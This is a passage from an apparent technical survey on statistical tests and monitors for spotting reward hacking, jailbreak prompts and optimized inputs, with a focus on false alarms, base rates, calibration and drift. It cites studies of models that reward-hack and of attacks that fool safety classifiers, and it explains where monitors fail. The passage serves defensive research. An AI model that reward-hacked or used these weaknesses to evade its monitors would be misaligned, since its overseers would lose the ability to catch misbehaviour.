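The evidence for the separation consists mostly of plots, which don't establish a false positive rate. The nominal rate is 1 percent, but Miao and colleagues discard outlying reference answers to make the reference data look Gaussian. If a tester then recomputes the covariance, ordinary answers look farther out than they should. In two dimensions, for example, discarding the outermost 10 percent would raise the real false positive rate from 1 percent to about 3 percent.

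The test depends strongly on the choice of latent space. In a standard reward model's space, outliers didn't reliably correspond to reward hacking. Even in InfoRM's space, the groups overlapped heavily under ordinary Euclidean distance. The bottleneck works because it keeps information relevant to human preferences, so the tester needs preference data that covers the kind of failure being tested for. Without such data, an answer optimized to recommend one brand of coffee might not stand out.

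Miao and colleagues also used the distance as a penalty during training. On prompts about harmful requests, GPT-4 preferred the Llama 2 model trained with the penalty in 39 percent of comparisons and the one trained without it in 16 percent. The rest were ties. The penalized models also had few outliers, but this is expected from the penalty, so only GPT-4's judgements are independent evidence of an improvement.

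The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that anomaly detection based on simple states and how often a system visits them is no longer adequate for detecting reward hacking, and that testers need to analyse meaning and hidden states. Much of the recent work on hidden states uses trained classifiers, which are not typicality tests. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three language models, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking, then trained a classifier to tell the two versions' activations apart.

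In tests on new model versions trained on mixtures, the classifier's average score rose with the share of reward-hacking examples. On versions with only 5 percent of such examples, its F1 scores against GPT-4o's verdicts were 0.76 to 0.91, where F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hacks that are caught. However, the two training sets differ in source and style as well as in honesty, so the classifier may have partly learned to detect which dataset a model was trained on.

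### Testers with a fixed reference and testers without one

How well these tests can work depends on what the tester can compare an output with. A tester who has the starting model is in the best position. They can use it as a fixed reference, generating thousands of answers to the same prompt, computing any statistic and seeing where the suspicious answer falls. If they also have the optimized model, they can compute the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to the answer, which is the most powerful statistic for telling the models apart. But the starting model may already have had reward training, in which case the comparison shows only what the latest round added.

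Someone who holds only past outputs has to assume that most of them were ordinary. Suppose a share c of the reference outputs came from the same optimizer that the tester is looking for. If the test flags a share a of the reference, the optimized outputs can account for at most all of those flags, so

power ≤ a/c.

A test that flags 1 percent of the reference outputs can catch at most 10 percent of optimized outputs if a tenth of the reference is optimized, or 2 percent if half of it is. Collecting more past outputs from the same source doesn't raise this limit. In the Goodfire experiments, reward hacking appeared in up to 96 percent of attempts. At that rate, the limit would be about 1.04 percent, and the test could flag up to a quarter of the honest attempts.

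A typicality test can flag unselected images and pass selected ones if its reference images were themselves selected. Suppose everyone generates ten images and posts only the one with the highest aesthetic score. A tester who uses posted images as the reference and sets the threshold to flag the lowest-scoring 1 percent of them would flag 63 percent of unselected images, because a single image usually scores lower than the best of ten. New best-of-ten images would pass 99 percent of the time.

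The reference sample can also drift gradually. Suppose training shifts some statistic by a tenth of a standard deviation every month, and the tester compares each month's outputs with the previous month's. A two-sided test set to flag 1 percent of ordinary outputs would flag about 1.04 percent each month. After two years, the same test would flag about 43 percent if it compared new outputs with ones saved before the drift began. Keeping an old, trusted sample is therefore worthwhile, although harmless changes in topic and style will also accumulate over that time.

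*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) reports a similar result with language-model judges. It used 517 coding sessions, of which 249 were honest and the rest hacked. GPT-5.2 scored 45 percent when it judged sessions one at a time and 63 percent when it could compare sessions in a group. The score is an F1 averaged over honest and hacked sessions, and coin flips would get about 50 percent on the single sessions. Detection was easier in groups with more honest sessions, which would make sense if the judge used the rest of the group as its reference. However, the experiment tested a language model's judgement on artificial sessions, so it is only indirect evidence about statistical tests on real outputs.

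Someone who sees a single output has no sample to compare it with, so they have to rely on a reference such as a public language model or their own sense of how people write. If optimized text fills the web, both references will gradually shift toward it, and its patterns will come to look normal. Freezing the reference would stop this shift, but the tester may have no way to find out how much optimized text has already influenced it.

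A single output can still be enough if the tester knows the task and can check whether the output does it. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 5,021 transcripts, one at a time, and asked whether each contained reward hacking. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.962. False positive rates ranged from 2.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3 percent for GPT-5 Nano. This approach depends less on what is typical, because a program that overwrites its own grading function is suspicious however common the trick has become. But the judge must be able to follow what happened. On long sessions in which a model used tools, the four strongest judges with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate than on the other transcripts, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 percentage points lower.

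## Live traffic: false alarms, changing use and batch size

Benchmarks usually contain a large share of anomalous samples, but in a live system optimized samples may be so rare that even a good test raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 prompts in a million are optimized, and a test has 95 percent power and a false positive rate of 1 percent. It flags 95 of the optimized prompts and about 10,000 ordinary ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the same power, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 10,500.

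People often judge a test by its error rates and forget how rare the target is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that it applies to computer intrusion detection. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a false positive rate must be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands. Its developers found far more false positives than they expected and later traced them to the base rate. They recommend having analysts sort through the alarms, because a stricter threshold could miss real attacks.

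### A second check

Running a second test on the flagged prompts can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first test and its errors are independent of the first test's, it keeps 90 of the 95 correct alarms but only about 100 of the 10,000 false ones. Nearly half of the remaining alarms are then correct.

But two tests often raise false alarms on the same prompts. For example, a perplexity filter and a test on embeddings may both flag a long block of code. If each test has a false positive rate a, and ρ is the correlation between their false alarms, the second test repeats a false alarm from the first with probability a + ρ(1 − a). The table assumes that the tests still detect optimized prompts independently.

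| Correlation (ρ) | False alarms left | Correct alarms left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 1,090 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 3,070 | 90 | 3% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 90 | 1% |

Even a weak correlation removes most of the benefit, so a second test should use a different kind of evidence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared a probe on a model's activations with classifiers, which were separate language models trained to recognize harmful exchanges. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. These correlations were measured on attacks, so they don't show how often the two methods would flag the same harmless prompt.

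Disagreement between two checks can be evidence of optimization. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used GCG to optimize suffixes against one safety classifier and kept 49 prompts that this classifier then scored as safe. A second classifier, which the attack hadn't targeted, disagreed strongly enough to raise an alarm on 37 of them. Random suffixes of the same length raised an alarm on only 6, which is good evidence that the signal responds to optimization and not just to gibberish.

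Leong set that alarm's threshold to flag about 5 percent of clean prompts, which would produce about 50,000 false alarms per million clean prompts. An attacker can also target both classifiers. In a separate experiment with two versions of the same classifier, optimizing against both at once fooled them on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally scored as unsafe.

### Rare samples in a large batch

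Pooling samples helps less when most of them are ordinary. Suppose optimization shifts 1 percent of a batch by three standard deviations. The batch mean then moves by only 0.03 standard deviations. The mean of m ordinary samples has a standard deviation of 1/√m, so a four-sigma signal requires

0.03 √m = 4, or m ≈ 17,800.

If optimization shifts only 0.1 percent of the batch, the required sample size rises a hundredfold, to about 1.8 million, because it grows with the inverse square of the shifted fraction. The same effect weakened the kernel test of Grosse and colleagues when they mixed clean images into attacked batches.

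Counting extreme samples works much better here. Only 0.135 percent of ordinary samples lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, but half of the shifted ones do. In a batch of 1,700, the tester would expect about 2.3 such samples if nothing had been optimized, and about 10.8 if 1 percent had been shifted. An exact calculation shows that the count needs a batch of about this size to match the four-sigma test on the mean. If optimization shifts every sample slightly, the test on the mean works better.

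| Change | Samples needed using the mean | Samples needed using the count above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of samples shift by 3 standard deviations | 17,800 | 1,700 |
| All samples shift by 0.1 standard deviations | 1,600 | 81,000 |

The maximum is best when very few samples change but those few change a lot. If one sample in 10,000 shifts by eight standard deviations, the batch mean barely moves. A threshold of six standard deviations on the maximum would catch that sample about 98 percent of the time and raise a false alarm in about one batch in 100,000. But with the 1 percent of samples shifted by three standard deviations, the maximum has about 28 percent power at 17,800 samples, while the mean has 50 percent at the same false positive rate.

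The maximum also grows with the number of ordinary samples, as the winning score does in best-of-n selection, so a threshold that works for short prompts can fail on long ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) encountered both problems with probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose thresholds using short prompts, then tested the probes on requests embedded in very long collections of code.

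| How the probe combines token scores | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Highest single-token scores | 44.0% | 0.0% |

These probes were trained on labelled attacks, so they aren't typicality tests, but they have the same dilution problem. Averaging scores over short windows was a good compromise because an attack fills a whole window and raises its average, while an isolated high score among ordinary tokens has little effect on the average.

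If optimized samples keep arriving, a tester can accumulate evidence. Leong simulated a stream of classifier scores and compared two monitors. The first compared the latest 100 scores using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It reached 80 percent detection only when shifted scores made up at least 20 percent of the stream. The second kept a running total, similar to the one in Alshaalan and Rodrigues' entropy detector. It needed only 4 percent of the scores to be shifted, but took about 930 samples to respond. The simulation started each monitor exactly when the shift began, which a real tester couldn't arrange.

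### Ordinary changes that look anomalous

A batch large enough to reveal rare optimization can also reveal tiny harmless changes. If a new group of users moves the average of a statistic by 0.03 standard deviations, a test on the mean of 17,800 samples gives the same four-sigma signal as in the optimized example. The tail count is less sensitive to this kind of drift. The same shift would raise the expected number of extreme samples in a batch of 1,700 only from 2.3 to 2.5. But the tail count can't distinguish 1 percent of optimized prompts from 1 percent of harmless prompts in a new language if both have the same scores.

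In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how badly a threshold can transfer to real users' prompts. They set thresholds on 200 curated instructions, aiming for a 5 percent false positive rate, then applied them to harmless prompts from two logs of chatbot use. Across four language models, windowed perplexity flagged 12 to 17 percent of these prompts. A detector called MTK flagged 12 to 27 percent on one of the logs. MTK tracks how a prompt's activations relate to those of reference prompts from layer to layer, and flags patterns unusual for harmless prompts.

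Leong found a similar effect with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor. Its false alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent when the stream mixed harmless conversation, code and creative writing. Leong had first removed every prompt that the safety classifier scored as unsafe, including 62 percent of the creative writing. Real traffic would still contain those prompts, so it could cause more false alarms.

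T3 scored well at detecting policy-violating code and toxic text in many languages. But Ganguly and colleagues compared these examples only with general instructions, so the scores don't show how often T3 would flag harmless code or an ordinary question in Turkish.

Images have the same problem. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) measured how often monitors detected a switch from one collection of aerial photographs to another. Larger windows generally raised the detection rate, though one test had a high rate even with the smallest window. For someone looking for hidden optimization, all of these detections would be false alarms. A new camera or an update to image-processing software could also cause false alarms.

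A monitor can raise a false alarm when traffic switches between familiar sources. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tested rules that check a stream of prompts for an unfamiliar source. One rule raised an alarm on 0.6 percent of streams from a single known source, but on 10.3 percent of streams that switched from one known source to another. A different rule flagged only 0.3 percent of the switching streams, so testers should include such switches when they choose a rule.

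### Setting the threshold with conformal p-values

A tester can control the false positive rate without a correct model of ordinary data. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the standard method. The tester sets aside n ordinary samples for calibration, scores them with any detector, and counts how many score at least as anomalous as the new sample. If that number is T, the p-value is

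p = (T + 1)/(n + 1).

The guarantee assumes that the calibration samples and the new sample are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint distribution. The new sample's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance that p is at most 0.01 is at most 1 percent. A poor model can reduce the test's power but doesn't affect this limit.

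PixelDefend used the same formula with the model's own training images as the calibration set, which breaks exchangeability if the model fits those images better than new ones. The calibration samples must not come from the training data.

The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 200 calibration samples and a nominal rate of 5 percent, the actual rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points across calibration sets. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore treated only rates above about 9 percent as clear evidence of a mismatch.

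Very low false positive rates require far more calibration data. With n calibration samples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false positive rate of one in 10,500 requires about 10,500 samples. A tester might instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged samples that are ordinary. To keep this rate to at most q across N tested samples, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values and flags the k smallest, where k is the largest number for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/N. Flagging 100 prompts out of a million with q = 10 percent requires their p-values to be at most 0.00001, which takes about 100,000 calibration prompts.

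Bates and colleagues prove that this procedure remains valid on average when all the p-values share one calibration set. Combining the p-values into a single test of the whole batch is riskier, because an unrepresentative calibration set pushes them all in the same direction, and larger batches don't average this error away. Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values and normally assumes that they are independent. With a large calibration set and a nominal false positive rate of 5 percent, its actual rate is about 20.5 percent when the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, and approaches 50 percent as the batch grows further. The tester can adjust the threshold to correct for this.

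### Recalibration and what it costs

Harmless drift breaks exchangeability, so the tester has to recalibrate on current traffic. In Leong's experiment, recalibrating lowered the false alarm rate from 23.4 to 2.6 percent. Recent traffic may contain optimized samples, but they matter little when only one prompt in 10,000 is optimized and the threshold flags 1 percent of prompts.

The larger problem is lost detection power. When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated windowed perplexity on real users' prompts, its average detection rate over twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 23–36 percent to 12–25 percent. At a nominal false positive rate of 1 percent, the average was only 9–17 percent. Detection varied widely between attacks. With three of the four models, the filter still caught every prompt from one suffix attack, but it did much worse on fluent attacks.

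A small change in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks MTK catches. On the same suffix attack with Llama 2, its AUROC was 0.94, yet it caught only 11 percent of attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4 percent. At 7.6 percent, it caught all of them. No detector based on a model's internals averaged more than 42 percent detection at a nominal false positive rate of 1 percent, although the best average AUROC was 0.96.

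A tester can reweight old calibration samples to resemble current traffic instead of collecting new ones. Each weight is the estimated ratio of a sample's density under new traffic to its density under old traffic. Leong found that this failed for three of four safety classifiers. The ratio estimator separated old and new samples perfectly, so it gave every old sample the same minimum weight and the reweighting had no effect. Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions largely fixed the problem in the two cases tested. However, the old samples in this experiment were all harmless and the new ones all harmful. A tester who treats such a change as harmless drift risks adjusting the threshold to accept an attack.

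### Measurements from real use

Studies described as evidence from production measure different things. Ganguly and colleagues base their claim that T3 is ready for production on a throughput test. Leong built the varied traffic from public datasets. Kramár and colleagues generated their long prompts, although their results informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini. Tehabsim and colleagues used prompts written by real people, but analysed logs rather than running a live monitor.

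For a month from December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran their safeguards on live requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system's decisions don't affect users. A probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05 percent of all traffic. Since the flagged exchanges include any real attacks, the false positive rate was at most about 0.05 percent.

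The same work shows that refusal rates on live traffic can also fall below the rate set in calibration. Cunningham and colleagues had set the thresholds of two earlier systems to refuse 0.1 percent of prompts from WildChat, a public log of chatbot use. On live traffic, those systems refused only 0.073 and 0.038 percent.

Live traffic is unlabeled, so the flag rate doesn't measure missed attacks. To estimate robustness, Cunningham and colleagues had people attack the system for about 1,700 hours. The attackers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

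The second stage of this system is trained to recognize specific harms related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A typicality test could also serve as a first stage that takes little compute, since a false alarm there would lead only to closer inspection. But if the objective is hidden, the second stage has no known harms to check for. A reviewer would need other evidence, such as a record of how each prompt was produced, to separate the 95 optimized prompts from the 10,000 ordinary ones.
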